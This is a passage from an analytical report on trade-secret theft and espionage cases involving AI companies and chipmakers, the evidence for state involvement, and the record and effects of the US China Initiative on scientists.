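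On 24 November Tse agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond. Alfozan was to pay $500,000 and three long-term friends were to guarantee the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). He has to wear an ankle monitor, live at home in Millbrae and stay in northern California. The trial is set for January 2027.

Reports differ on Tse's reasons for granting bail. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reported in *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026) that Tse saw no imminent risk of flight. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* gave the reason as insufficient evidence that Alfozan was spying for the Saudi government. Tse did not clear Alfozan under either account, because a bail ruling decides only where a defendant waits for trial.

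The next day prosecutors moved to revoke the release. They argued that Alfozan's ties to Saudi Arabia, including extensive communications with government officials, gave him as much reason to flee as they had in October. The court set a hearing for the afternoon of 3 December.

### Apple's car project

Between 2018 and 2023, prosecutors charged three engineers from Apple's secret self-driving car project, which the company abandoned in 2024. All three men had worked on parts of the AI system that a self-driving car needs to recognise what its sensors pick up and decide how to steer.

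Xiaolang Zhang designed and tested circuit boards that processed sensor data at Apple. In April 2018 he returned from paternity leave, part of which he had spent in China, and told his supervisor he was resigning. He then mentioned that he was joining XPeng, a private Chinese carmaker. The supervisor found him evasive and called in Apple's security team, which found that his activity on the company network had risen sharply in the days before the meeting. Camera footage showed him entering the project's laboratories on a Saturday night during his leave and walking out with a box.

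Zhang admitted to Apple that he had taken circuit boards and a server and copied files to his wife's laptop. FBI agents arrested him that July at San Jose airport, on his way to China. In August 2022 he pleaded guilty to one count of theft of trade secrets for stealing a 25-page set of circuit-board schematics. In February 2024 a judge sentenced him to 120 days in prison and ordered him to pay about $147,000 in restitution. XPeng said it had no indication that he had given the company anything from Apple. His guilty plea does not establish that XPeng asked for the schematics or received them.

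In January 2019 a colleague reported seeing Jizhong Chen take photographs in the project's workspace. Investigators found that he had backed up his work computer to a personal hard drive, which held more than 2,000 files, including manuals and schematics. He told Apple the copy was an "insurance policy" he had made after the company put him on a performance improvement plan. He had also applied for a job at a Chinese self-driving company, and FBI agents arrested him shortly before he was due to fly to China. His explanation is compatible with the job application, so his intent is harder to establish than Zhang's. Prosecutors charged him with theft of trade secrets, and the case was still pending in May 2023.

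That month prosecutors announced six counts of theft or attempted theft of trade secrets against Weibao Wang, a software engineer who had left Apple five years earlier. According to the indictment, Wang accepted a job with the American subsidiary of a Chinese self-driving company in November 2017 and kept working at Apple for more than four months without telling the company. After he left, Apple checked its logs and found that he had opened large amounts of sensitive material in his last days there. When FBI agents searched his home in June 2018, he told them he had no plans to travel. He flew to Guangzhou that night on a one-way ticket. He was in China when prosecutors announced the charges, and he will probably not be tried as long as he stays there.

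Self-driving cars were a Chinese national priority throughout these years, so the Chinese state stood to benefit from all three alleged thefts. Prosecutors charged none of the men with economic espionage. Two of them were drawn to private Chinese firms while working at Apple, when those firms were hiring engineers from across Silicon Valley, and the third had applied to such a firm.

### Processor secrets and a trip to Iran

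In February 2026 the Justice Department announced an indictment of three engineers in Silicon Valley: Samaneh Ghandali, her sister Soroor Ghandali, and Samaneh's husband, Mohammadjavad Khosravi. Both sisters had worked at Google. Khosravi worked at another company on Snapdragon processors, which run many smartphones. Prosecutors charged all three with conspiracy to steal trade secrets, theft and attempted theft of trade secrets, and obstruction of justice.

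The Google material allegedly concerned processor security and cryptography, including for the Tensor chip in Google's Pixel phones. Unlike the Tensor Processing Unit in Ding's case, Tensor is a phone chip, and Google does not train its large models on it. This case belongs with the AI cases because of the company and the skills involved, but the documents would do little to help a country build an AI data centre.

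Prosecutors say the sisters moved files to messaging-platform channels labeled with the defendants' first names, and from there to personal devices and each other's work devices. Google's security systems detected Samaneh Ghandali's activity in August 2023, and the company cut off her access. She then signed a statement that she had not shared confidential information outside Google. According to the indictment, she and her husband later photographed their screens, which leaves no record of a file transfer. The night before the couple travelled to Iran in December 2023, she allegedly took about 24 pictures of his work screen, which were then opened in Iran on a device associated with her.

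"Sending secrets to Iran" is a fair summary of the allegation, but it suggests a recipient, and prosecutors have not named one. The announcement supports the claim that an engineer looked at stolen photographs while in Iran, not that the engineer gave them to the Iranian government. Prosecutors did not charge economic espionage.

### When the recipient is an American rival

Xuechen Li was an early engineer at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, where he worked on the Grok models. In August 2025 xAI sued Li, alleging that he had sold about $7 million of xAI stock, accepted a job at OpenAI, and copied confidential files from his work laptop to a personal storage system. According to the complaint, Li renamed files and deleted logs to hide the copying, then admitted the copying at a meeting with the company. Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. Such orders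 protect the claimant during a case and do not establish that the theft took place.

Li allegedly followed nearly the same sequence as Zhang, with a job offer, a burst of copying, the use of a personal device and a resignation, but the recipient was different. The allegations don't involve any government. If Li had accepted a job in Beijing instead, the press would probably have reported the same facts as Chinese espionage, even with no more evidence of state involvement than there is now.

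xAI went on to sue OpenAI itself, accusing it of hiring engineers to get at xAI's secrets. In February 2026 Lin dismissed that complaint, while allowing xAI to file an amended one, because xAI had not alleged enough about what OpenAI itself had done. It was not enough that people had taken files and then received offers from OpenAI. Lin was dealing with a company, but the reasoning carries over to states. When a thief moves to a new employer or a new country, someone still has to show what the recipient asked for, knew or used.

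In an older case, Anthony Levandowski downloaded thousands of files from Google's self-driving car project before leaving in 2016 to found a start-up, which Uber soon bought. He pleaded guilty to one count of theft of trade secrets and in 2020 was sentenced to 18 months in prison, longer than either Zhang's sentence or Ding's. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

Other disputes went only to civil court. Tesla sued Guangzhi Cao, who had uploaded source code for its Autopilot driving software to a personal iCloud account before joining XPeng. He denied stealing the code and settled in 2021 by paying Tesla. In September 2025 Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, sued its rival Mercor and a former Scale employee over documents about customers that he had kept in a personal drive.

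### What the cases have in common

| Defendant and employer | Material | Expected recipient | Charge or claim | Result in court | State involvement shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | AI chip and data-centre designs | His own start-up in China | Economic espionage; trade-secret theft | Guilty of theft, acquitted of espionage | Stood to benefit |
| Alfozan, OpenAI | Executives' conversations (alleged) | Unknown | Intercepting oral communications | Pleaded not guilty | None |
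| Zhang, Apple | Circuit-board schematics | XPeng | Trade-secret theft | Pleaded guilty; 120 days | Stood to benefit |
| Chen, Apple | Manuals, schematics, photographs (alleged) | Possibly a Chinese car company | Trade-secret theft | Pending in May 2023 | At most, stood to benefit |
| Wang, Apple | Self-driving software (alleged) | A Chinese car company | Trade-secret theft, six counts | None; left for China | At most, stood to benefit |
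| Ghandali sisters and Khosravi, Google and others | Phone-processor security (alleged) | Unnamed; some images opened in Iran | Trade-secret theft; obstruction | Indicted in February 2026 | At most, stood to benefit |
| Li, xAI | Files on Grok (alleged) | OpenAI | Civil suit | Temporary order against him | None |
| Levandowski, Google | Self-driving project files | His own start-up, later Uber | Trade-secret theft | Pleaded guilty; 18 months; pardoned | None |
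| Cao, Tesla | Autopilot source code | XPeng | Civil suit | Settled | At most, stood to benefit |

The methods were unsophisticated. Nearly everyone in the table had permission to open the files and copied them with everyday tools, such as a personal cloud account, a hard drive, a spouse's laptop or a phone camera. The exception is Alfozan, who allegedly entered a room he was not allowed to enter and left equipment there. Most of the others were changing jobs or looking for a new one, and did much of the copying shortly before they left.

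Companies often had a record of the copying but did not look at it until someone behaved oddly. Zhang's supervisor thought he was being evasive, Chen's colleague saw a camera, and Apple checked Wang's logs only after he had left. The cases therefore reveal much more about what prompts a company to investigate than about how theft usually happens.

Nobody knows what share of careless or careful thieves companies catch, but a made-up example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose 20 insiders steal from AI companies, ten carelessly and ten carefully, and the companies catch half of the careless thieves but only one in ten of the careful ones. The public record would contain five careless thieves and one careful one. A reader would conclude that most insider thieves are careless, when half were careful.

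Geography also distorts the record. Most of these companies are in California, where the FBI can arrest a suspect at the airport and where prosecutors and companies file their accusations in public. Someone who steals from a laboratory in Hangzhou or Paris may never appear in an English-language court record. Someone who steals from an American company won't appear in one either if the company decides that the publicity and exposed secrets of a trial would harm it more than the theft did.

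The same filter hides the kind of insider an intelligence service would most want. If a recruited agent stays in the job, reads only what the work requires and describes it to a handler in conversation, there is no large transfer to detect and no resignation to prompt a search of the logs. The lack of any "ordered" case in the table is therefore only weak evidence that states are not running such agents, though it is not evidence that they are.

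## Espionage cases in the chip industry

None of the cases against AI engineers showed that a foreign company had turned stolen files into a product, but the chip cases come closer to showing this. South Korean prosecutors say that a Chinese rival used one stolen manufacturing process to make its memory chips. In chip cases, prosecutors have also taken companies to court as well as engineers.

Advanced AI runs on hardware that very few firms can make. Taiwan's chip industry, led by TSMC, produces over 90 percent of the most advanced chips. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron supply nearly all the fast memory that sits beside AI processors. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial seller of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. In October 2026 it reported record sales and warned that it could not keep up with AI demand, according to Euronews' *ASML фиксирует рекордные продажи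 €11,7 млрд, но не успевает за спросом ИИ* (2026).

A rival can buy a finished chip and examine it under a microscope, but this does not reveal the gases, temperatures and timings used to make it. Those are in the process recipe, which for a modern memory chip has hundreds of steps. Small errors add up over so many steps. If each of 620 steps ruined 1 percent of the chips, only about two in a thousand would work at the end, compared with more than half if each step ruined 0.1 percent. A thief hopes to skip the years of engineering needed for that improvement.

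### Micron, UMC and Fujian Jinhua

Fujian Jinhua is a state-owned Chinese company founded in 2016 to make DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. It had no DRAM technology, so it paid the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC to develop some. UMC hired engineers from the Taiwanese subsidiary of Micron, America's largest memory maker. According to American prosecutors, the engineers brought Micron's secrets with them.

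The Justice Department charged UMC and Jinhua in 2018. Taipei Times (2020) described the case as the first filed under the China Initiative. In October 2020, UMC pleaded guilty to one count of receiving and possessing a stolen trade secret. It agreed to help prosecute Jinhua and to pay $60 million, at the time the second-largest fine in an American criminal trade-secrets case. In return, prosecutors dropped the economic espionage allegations against UMC. A Taiwanese court had also convicted UMC that year, though an appeals court later cut its fine from NT$100 million to NT$20 million.

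In February 2024, Judge Maxine Chesney acquitted Jinhua after a trial without a jury, even though UMC had helped prosecutors. She concluded that they had failed to prove that Jinhua misappropriated Micron's data, according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges*. UMC's plea established that a Micron secret had reached UMC, but not what Jinhua received or knew.

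The case against Jinhua failed because prosecutors could not prove the company's part in the theft. Its link to a government was easy to show, since the state owned it. Linwei Ding's case failed for nearly the opposite reason.

### Samsung and CXMT

South Korean courts have convicted several people of giving Samsung's process for 18-nanometre DRAM to ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's leading DRAM maker. (The figure refers to a generation of technology, and smaller numbers are newer.) Samsung had spent about 1.6 trillion won, or more than $1 billion, developing the process, which South Korea lists as a national core technology. The city of Hefei helped to fund CXMT from its founding in 2016.

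A former Samsung department head surnamed Kim took data on seven critical processes to CXMT, according to prosecutors. Kim and several accomplices also took drawings of another company's deposition machines, which lay thin films on a chip, and put the drawings on a shared server. Asia Business Daily's *'Semiconductor Technology Leak to China'* reported that the case began with a tip from South Korea's intelligence service in May 2023.

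The trial court sentenced Kim to seven years. An appeals court reduced this to six, partly because it found that Kim had not directly taken part in leaking some of the core technology, according to Asia Today's *Ex-Samsung manager gets 6 years, 4 months in chip leak case*. The Supreme Court then sent the case back, holding that accomplices commit a separate crime each time they pass secrets to one another, as Financial News' *Is Stealing Technology the End of It* (2026) explained. Prosecutors asked for 20 years at the retrial. In April 2026 the court imposed six years and four months.

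While investigating Kim, prosecutors found a larger group, and in December 2025 they charged ten more people. According to a Reuters report carried by 96.3 Jack FM, prosecutors alleged that a Samsung researcher who was about to join CXMT had copied hundreds of process steps by hand. Software that monitors for large file transfers cannot detect handwritten copying.

One of the ten, a former Samsung researcher surnamed Jeon, received a seven-year prison sentence in April 2026, according to Reuters' *Former Samsung Electronics researcher jailed for leaking chip technology to Chinese firm* (2026). CXMT had paid Jeon 2.9 billion won, or about $2 million. In October, an appeals court cut the sentence to five years, according to 이's *'CXMT 유출 혐의' 전직 삼성맨 2심 징역 5년 선고* (2026).

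The most serious allegation concerns CXMT itself. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM* summarised leaked court documents in which prosecutors describe a plan called "Project Hefei". A former head of DRAM development at Samsung allegedly drew it up at CXMT around August 2016, with these deadlines:

- September 2016: obtain Samsung's 620-step process recipe
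- October 2016: hire key Samsung engineers
- July 2017: finish research and development
- August 2018: produce 10,000 wafers a month (a wafer is the silicon disc from which a factory cuts chips)

If the document is genuine, the theft was company policy rather than the initiative of a few job-seekers. The headline attributes this account to a South Korean court, but the article attributes it to the prosecution. The ten defendants are all individuals, so CXMT has not had to answer the allegation as a defendant.

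In September 2026, a former Samsung manager admitted wrongdoing for the first time, on appeal, and told the court that the process CXMT used was Samsung's, according to 채 (2026), in *"100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다*. The manager was in a position to know, but was also asking for a shorter sentence, and courts often reward confessions.

The Chinese state stood to benefit because of Hefei's money, but no reporting on the trials shows that officials offered that money in return for Samsung's process.

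### TSMC and Tokyo Electron

Chen Li-ming received the heaviest sentence in any of these cases, 10 years, after helping a Japanese company. He had left TSMC to work in marketing at Tokyo Electron Taiwan, whose parent company makes chip-manufacturing equipment. From 2023 to 2025 he repeatedly asked former colleagues for confidential information about the etching machines in TSMC's 2-nanometre process, its most advanced at the time, and they let him photograph files. Tokyo Electron could use the data to improve its own machines and win more orders from TSMC, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026).

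TSMC noticed unusual access to the files and complained to prosecutors in July 2025. In April 2026, Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court sentenced Chen to ten years in prison and three TSMC engineers to two, three and six years. Bruyas (2026) reported in *TSMC trade secrets case yields first convictions in Taiwan* that the engineer sentenced to six years, Chen Wei-chieh, had opened files on an even newer process and had neither fully confessed nor obtained TSMC's forgiveness.

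The court also convicted Tokyo Electron Taiwan of failing to supervise Chen. It suspended the fine on condition that the company pay NT$100 million to TSMC and NT$50 million to the treasury, about $4.8 million in all. On 30 July 2026 the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' last appeals, according to Taipei Times (2026). A Tokyo Electron employee who had deleted photographs of TSMC's files was still appealing a ten-month suspended sentence.

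Nobody alleged that Japan's government was involved. The judge said Chen had mainly wanted to "improve his personal work performance", according to an Associated Press report carried by WOKV. TSMC told the court that its secrets had gone no further than Tokyo Electron Taiwan and the Japanese parent, which denied any organisational involvement. Chen was a salesman who stole from TSMC to please it as a customer, and his sentence was ten times as long as Ding's.

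### ASML

In ASML's best-known case, former employees of its Silicon Valley subsidiary founded XTAL in 2014 and took software that corrects distortions in printing very small circuits. A jury found in 2018 that XTAL had stolen trade secrets, and in 2019 a judge awarded ASML $845 million. XTAL was already bankrupt, so ASML took most of its intellectual property instead.

That year the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad* linked the theft to the Chinese government. ASML rejected the claim of a "national conspiracy". It said that a handful of employees had stolen to enrich themselves, and that XTAL had planned to sell its product to an ASML customer in South Korea. ASML's denial deserves some weight because it was the victim, but it also sold many machines to China and had reason to avoid a quarrel. Three years later ASML warned that Dongfang Jingyuan, a Beijing company with ties to XTAL,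 might be selling products in China that infringed its rights. Dongfang denied it.

In 2023 ASML disclosed that a former employee in China had taken data about its technology. The Dutch newspaper *NRC* reported that this person later worked for Huawei, but this does not establish that Huawei received the data.

In the Dutch case, German A., a Russian engineer who had worked for ASML and the Dutch chipmaker NXP, admitted copying files and sending some to a person in Russia over the messaging app Signal. In July 2025 a court in Rotterdam sentenced him to three years in prison for breaking European Union sanctions imposed over the war in Ukraine. Because those sanctions forbid giving such technical help to anyone in Russia, the court did not need to decide whether an intelligence service had asked for the files.

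### Intrusions into chipmakers

Hackers have also stolen chip designs remotely. *NRC* reported in 2023 that a group called Chimera had been inside NXP's network undetected from late 2017 until early 2020. The hackers logged in with employees' passwords from earlier leaks at other companies, and got past the second login check by changing the phone numbers that received the codes. They sent stolen files to ordinary cloud-storage accounts. NXP said the breach caused no material damage, but companies have an incentive to play down breaches, and NXP may not know what a rival did with its designs.

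The Taiwanese security firm CyCraft had reported in 2020 that the same group, Chimera, broke into at least seven Taiwanese chip companies in 2018 and 2019 in search of designs and source code. CyCraft placed the hackers in mainland China, partly because they kept working hours common in the Chinese technology industry and took Chinese public holidays off. Their schedule is stronger evidence of where they lived than of who employed them.

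Proofpoint, an email-security company, reported that three China-aligned groups sent spear-phishing messages, which are deceptive emails written for a chosen target, to Taiwan's chip industry between March and June 2025. One group posed as graduate students looking for jobs and wrote to recruitment staff, who have to open attachments from strangers. Another pretended to be an investment firm and wrote to financial analysts who follow Taiwanese chipmakers. A third tried to steal login details. Proofpoint counted roughly 15 to 20 targeted organisations. It documented attempts, which an email-security company can see much more easily than any theft that follows.

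Private firms made all of these attributions, and no court has tested them. The attributions also concern the kind of operation that a government is most likely to run itself. The record of chip espionage therefore contains detailed proof about engineers who changed jobs but much thinner evidence about the cases where state involvement is more probable.

### How courts treat the foreign link

South Korean, Taiwanese and Dutch courts have convicted people of helping foreign recipients more readily than American courts have, mainly because the three countries' laws make the offense easier to prove.

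| Case | What prosecutors had to show about the foreign side | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung and CXMT (South Korea) | The defendant knew that the secrets would be used abroad | Kim: 6 years 4 months; Jeon: 5 years |
| TSMC and Tokyo Electron (Taiwan) | Use of a protected technology abroad, for the charge of "extraterritorial use" | Up to 10 years; company penalised |
| German A. (Netherlands) | The help went to someone in Russia | 3 years |
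| UMC (United States) | Nothing, for the count it admitted | Guilty plea; $60 million |
| Jinhua (United States) | Intended or known benefit to a foreign government or its instrumentality, for economic espionage | Acquitted |

An engineer who takes a chipmaking recipe to a new job in Hefei clearly meets the South Korean test. The city's investment in CXMT might also make the company a foreign instrumentality under American law, but no one has had to argue that, and a South Korean conviction does not settle the question.

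South Korea's Supreme Court has also been widening the range of technologies the law protects. In May 2026 it overturned the acquittal of a former Samsung Engineering employee who had taken technology for making ultra-pure water to a Chinese consulting firm. It ruled that the technology qualified for protection, according to Financial News' *Supreme Court Says Semiconductor 'Ultra-Pure Water Technology' Also Qualifies* (2026). Wang (2026) reported in *Ex-SK Hynix employee gets 18 months for leaking chip secrets* that a court in Seoul upheld an 18-month prison sentence for a former SK Hynix employee who had given image-sensor secrets to Chinese companies while applying to them for work.

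Such laws make sense for a country whose economy depends on a few chipmakers, but a conviction under them does not prove state espionage.

### Whether the recipients made the product

CXMT is the clearest success. Prosecutors say that in 2023 it became the fourth company in the world to mass-produce 18-nanometre DRAM (DIGITIMES). Estimates of its share of the world DRAM market range from about 5 percent (유, 2026, *‘수십조원 피해’ 메모리 기술 유출, 고작 징역 6년4개월… 국민 90% “처벌 강화해야”*) to 10 percent (Tom's Hardware).

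Project Hefei was meant to go from obtaining the recipe to volume production in less than two years, but by the prosecutors' dates it took about seven. The figure is about three years if one counts the memory CXMT was selling by about 2019, which used a slightly older process. Even with the whole recipe allegedly in hand, CXMT reached this generation roughly seven years after Samsung, which had begun mass production in 2016 and was making 12-nanometre memory by 2023.

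A recipe is written for particular machines in a particular factory, so engineers have to retune hundreds of steps when they move it to another. People who have done this before are therefore as valuable as the document. CXMT allegedly first tried to make 18-nanometre wafers from its engineers' collective memory, then planned a month later to obtain the written recipe, and a month after that to hire more Samsung engineers. This sequence suggests that memory was not enough and that the recipe would not be enough either.

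It is harder to say how much time the theft saved. Prosecutors argue that CXMT bypassed much of the usual research, and the testimony supports them. But CXMT also had public money, foreign equipment and old designs from Qimonda, a bankrupt German memory maker, so it might eventually have reached the same point without Samsung's secrets.

The estimates of harm have the same weakness. South Korean authorities put Samsung's lost sales at more than 5 trillion won, or about $3.5 billion, in 2024 alone. That figure depends on how much of CXMT's business would otherwise have gone to Samsung rather than to SK Hynix or Micron. Prosecutors also say the theft helped China move towards making high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM that AI processors need. This is plausible, because a company has to make good DRAM before it can stack it, but the convictions concerned the DRAM process.

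Jinhua did much worse. The United States cut it off from American equipment in 2018, before it could begin large-scale production, so it could not buy the machines it needed to make DRAM, whatever it knew about the process. Two years later, Tom's Hardware's *UMC to Pay U.S. Justice Department $60 Million for Infringing Micron's IP* still described it as no significant rival to Micron.

In lithography, the main difficulty is buying the machine. Reuters reported in December 2025, citing unnamed sources, that a team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype in Shenzhen of ASML's most advanced type of machine. The prototype could generate the extreme ultraviolet light that these machines use to print chips, but it had not yet produced a working chip. China's government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The project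 reportedly relied on hiring experienced engineers and taking apart older machines.

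## What the China Initiative's case record shows

On 1 November 2018 Jeff Sessions, then US Attorney General, launched the China Initiative and announced the charges against UMC and Fujian Jinhua. Over the next three years the Justice Department labelled dozens of prosecutions as part of the initiative. These cases are not a reliable measure of Chinese espionage in the United States, because the department chose which ones to include and only about a quarter involved a charge under the Economic Espionage Act.

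### From trade secrets to grant forms

The Department of Justice put John Demers, the head of its National Security Division, in charge of the programme, along with a senior FBI executive and five US Attorneys. Its first goal was to identify the most important trade-secret cases and assign enough investigators to finish them quickly. Another was to deal with "non-traditional collectors", meaning researchers in universities and laboratories whom China might co-opt.

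Prosecutors rarely had evidence that a professor had stolen anything, but they could often find an undisclosed tie to a Chinese university. Scientists who apply for US federal grants have to list their other jobs and funding, and knowingly leaving out a Chinese post may be a criminal false statement. It may also be wire fraud if the omission was part of a scheme to get the agency's money. Neither charge requires proof of a secret, a theft or a foreign government's involvement. But prosecutors must show that the scientist knew the answer was false and that it was material, meaning capable of influencing the agency's decision. Several cases failed on one of those points.

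### Counting the cases

In December 2021 Eileen Guo, Jess Aloe and Karen Hao of MIT Technology Review published a database of China Initiative cases. They started from the press releases on the Justice Department's web page for the programme, then added court records and interviews with lawyers, defendants' relatives and former officials. The department had never defined what made a case part of the programme. Two days after the journalists asked for comment, it removed 39 defendants from the page, including some whose prosecutions had failed.

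The journalists found:

- 77 cases with more than 150 defendants, counting both people and organisations
- 19 cases (25 percent) with a charge under the Economic Espionage Act
- 23 cases (30 percent) about "research integrity", mostly undisclosed Chinese ties, which made up about half of the new cases in 2020
- convictions of about a quarter of the defendants
- 130 people of Chinese heritage among the 148 individuals charged (88 percent)

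The conviction figure looks worse than it is because it includes unfinished cases. Many China Initiative defendants were hackers or officials in China whom the FBI will probably never arrest, and other cases were still open. About nine in ten federal defendants plead guilty, but that rate covers only finished cases.

The academics are a better test, because most of them lived in the United States and could be tried. Law360's *'Overheated'* counted nearly two dozen indicted academics, most of them charged over paperwork or alleged false statements to investigators, and found more dismissals than convictions. Thorp (2022), the editor of the *Science* journals, wrote in the editorial *The China Initiative must end* that investigators had found very little evidence, if any, of trade secrets reaching China prematurely.

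A programme aimed at China will mostly reach people with ties to China, so the 88 percent figure does not by itself show bias. The rate at which cases fail is a better test. If prosecutors charge one group on weaker evidence than another, a larger share of the cases against that group should fail.

In *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, the lawyer Andrew Kim examined 187 defendants charged under the Economic Espionage Act between 1997 and 2015. He concluded that those of Chinese or other Asian descent were twice as likely to be innocent as the rest. His larger 2021 study for the Committee of 100, an association of prominent Chinese Americans, covered 276 defendants up to 2020. He estimated that one in three Asian Americans accused of espionage may have been falsely accused.

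A failed prosecution does not show that the defendant did nothing wrong, so "innocent" is too strong a word. Kim also had to infer ancestry from names, and allowed for harmless explanations of the gap, such as evidence in China being harder to obtain. Still, the gap is large and suggests that the cases against Asian defendants were weaker. The gap also predates the programme. Stanford SCCEI's *Racial Profiling under the Economic Espionage Act* dates the sharp rise in charges against people of Chinese heritage to 2009, under President Obama.

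The Department of Justice (2020) justified its focus on China with a summary of its cases, which said that about 80 percent of economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state. In Kim's larger study, according to MIT Technology Review, China was the alleged beneficiary for slightly under half of the defendants. Both figures can be right because the department's covers only economic espionage, the rarer offence, while Kim also counted ordinary trade-secret theft. For trade-secret theft, the department claimed "at least some nexus to China" in around 60 percent of cases, and a nexus can be much looser than a benefit to the state.

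### Four professors

**Anming Hu**, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, was the first academic to stand trial under the programme. The FBI first suspected him of spying but found no evidence of it. In 2020 prosecutors charged him with hiding a part-time post at a Beijing university from NASA, which federal law bars from funding work with China. At the trial, an FBI agent admitted passing on false information about him. The jury could not agree, and in September 2021 the judge acquitted Hu of every charge, finding no evidence that he had meant to defraud NASA. The university later gave him his job back.

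Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, was arrested in January 2021 over ties he had allegedly omitted from a grant application to the Department of Energy. A year later prosecutors dropped all the charges, saying they could no longer meet their burden of proof, according to Dechert's *Department of Justice “China Initiative” Dead in Name, Alive in Substance*. Energy Department officials had told them that Chen did not have to disclose those ties. By the time prosecutors dropped the case, MIT had closed his laboratory and his research group had dispersed.

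**Charles Lieber**, a Harvard chemist with no Chinese ancestry, is the best-known academic convicted under the programme. He had agreed to take up to $50,000 a month from Wuhan University of Technology under a Chinese talent programme, then lied about it to federal investigators and left the income off his tax returns. A jury convicted him on all six counts in December 2021. The judge sentenced him in 2023 to the two days he had already spent in jail, six months of house arrest and a $50,000 fine. Prosecutors never accused him of giving China any secrets. In 2025 he moved to a Tsinghua University campus in Shenzhen.

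**Franklin Tao**, a chemist at the University of Kansas, was the first academic charged under the programme, in 2019. He had not told his university about a possible post at Fuzhou University. In 2022 a jury convicted him of three counts of wire fraud and one of making a false statement. The trial judge threw out the fraud convictions because Tao had done the research that federal agencies paid for, and there was no evidence that he had obtained money by deceiving them. In July 2024 an appeals court threw out the remaining conviction. It held that Tao's answer on a university form was not material, because prosecutors had not shown that it could have affected any federal funding decision.

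*Bimodal Bias against Chinese Scientists in the American Academy* (2026) describes both Chen and Tao as "falsely accused". That description fits Chen, but the court decided Tao's appeal on a narrower point and did not find that he had answered the form truthfully.

None of the four faced a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. Gorski and Toomey (2021), two lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union, argued that the government had criminalised employment and administrative matters in the cases of Hu and Tao, and later court rulings in Tao's case support their argument. Lieber's case shows that some scientists did hide large payments they received from China, but it is weak evidence of espionage because a university can pay for a scientist's time and reputation without receiving anything confidential.

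### What happened to scientists

*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022), the most cited study of the programme's effects, combines a survey with migration data. It appeared in a journal the following year.

Between December 2021 and March 2022, 1,304 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities answered the survey. Of these, 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42 percent were afraid to do research, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 percent wanted to avoid applying for more. Of the people avoiding grants, 84 percent feared legal liability for mistakes on forms, a reasonable fear after the cases above. Engineers and computer scientists were among the most likely to say they would avoid applying.

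Xie and colleagues ran the survey for the Asian American Scholar Forum, a group founded in response to Chen's arrest. The sample was not random, and worried people were probably more willing to take part, which Xie and colleagues acknowledge would exaggerate the programme's effect. The most common reason people gave for feeling unsafe was government investigations, at 67 percent, followed by anti-Asian hate and violence, at 65 percent. The pandemic had made such hostility worse, and respondents who had been insulted were more likely to think of leaving.

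Stanford SCCEI's *Reverse Brain Drain* reports that 19,955 scientists with Chinese surnames left the United States between 2010 and 2021, with annual departures rising from 900 to 2,621. The count covers those who first published from an American institution and later from a foreign one. Two-thirds of those who left in 2021 went to China, compared with just under half in 2010.

Stanford SCCEI also says that the programme accelerated the departures, which rose by 75 percent after 2018. The study's supplement, as quoted in Chemistry World, describes the faster rate only as "coinciding with the launch of the China Initiative". The distinction matters because most of the growth came before the programme could have caused it. By 2018 the number returning to China each year was already three to five times its 2005–2010 level.

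The later acceleration in departures has several possible causes. The pandemic began in early 2020. The United States shortened visas for some Chinese graduate students in 2018, and in 2020 it barred students and researchers with ties to institutions it linked to China's military. Chinese universities were also offering more money. The departure figures cover only people with Chinese surnames, so they cannot separate these causes. A comparison with scientists of Indian descent, for example, would at least have shown how many people left because of the pandemic.

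The study's one AI example has the same problem. Song-Chun Zhu, a leading computer-vision researcher at UCLA, returned to China to run an AI institute at Peking University. An article that circulated widely on Chinese social media thanked Donald Trump for sending him. The article shows how some people in China interpreted the move, but not why Zhu made it.

*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, does have a comparison group. It matched 6,926 US-based scientists who had written papers with Chinese colleagues to 13,685 who had worked only with people in other countries. Before 2019 the two groups looked similar. Afterwards, those with Chinese co-authors received 17.5 percent less federal funding a year than the others, and more of them changed research topics. By the end of 2021, 8 percent of them had stopped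 publishing, compared with 5 percent of the other group. The losses were concentrated in fields such as engineering and computing. Switching topics reduced the loss of funding for scientists in general, but not for those of Asian descent.

This is better evidence of harm, since the pandemic hit both groups. But it measures the effect of US–China tensions as a whole, including separate investigations by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Two of the 12 scientists interviewed for *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* had lost their NIH funding for several years because of those investigations. China also kept its borders nearly closed until 2023, which would have hurt collaborations with China most. The funding gap could mean that agencies rejected more applications or that frightened scientists submitted fewer.

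American universities kept hiring computer scientists of Chinese descent after the China Initiative began. *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) examined 1,078 such professors and found that about half had entered American academia after that point. This is at least as consistent with a hiring boom as with the paper's interpretation, which is that older professors were harmed. The paper's list covers only current professors, so it cannot show how many have left.

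As I read these studies, the fear was widespread, some people lost grants and careers because of it, and nobody has shown how many scientists the China Initiative itself drove abroad.

### The end of the programme and the campaign to restore it

Matthew Olsen, who took over the National Security Division in 2021, ended the programme on 23 February 2022 after a months-long review. In the speech announcing the decision, *Countering Nation-State Threats* (Olsen, 2022), he said that China's government "stands apart" as a threat, but that grouping cases under one country's name had "helped give rise to a harmful perception" that the department used a lower standard for people with ties to China. He also mentioned scientists' complaints about the grant cases and said that a wider range of hostile states called for a broader strategy.

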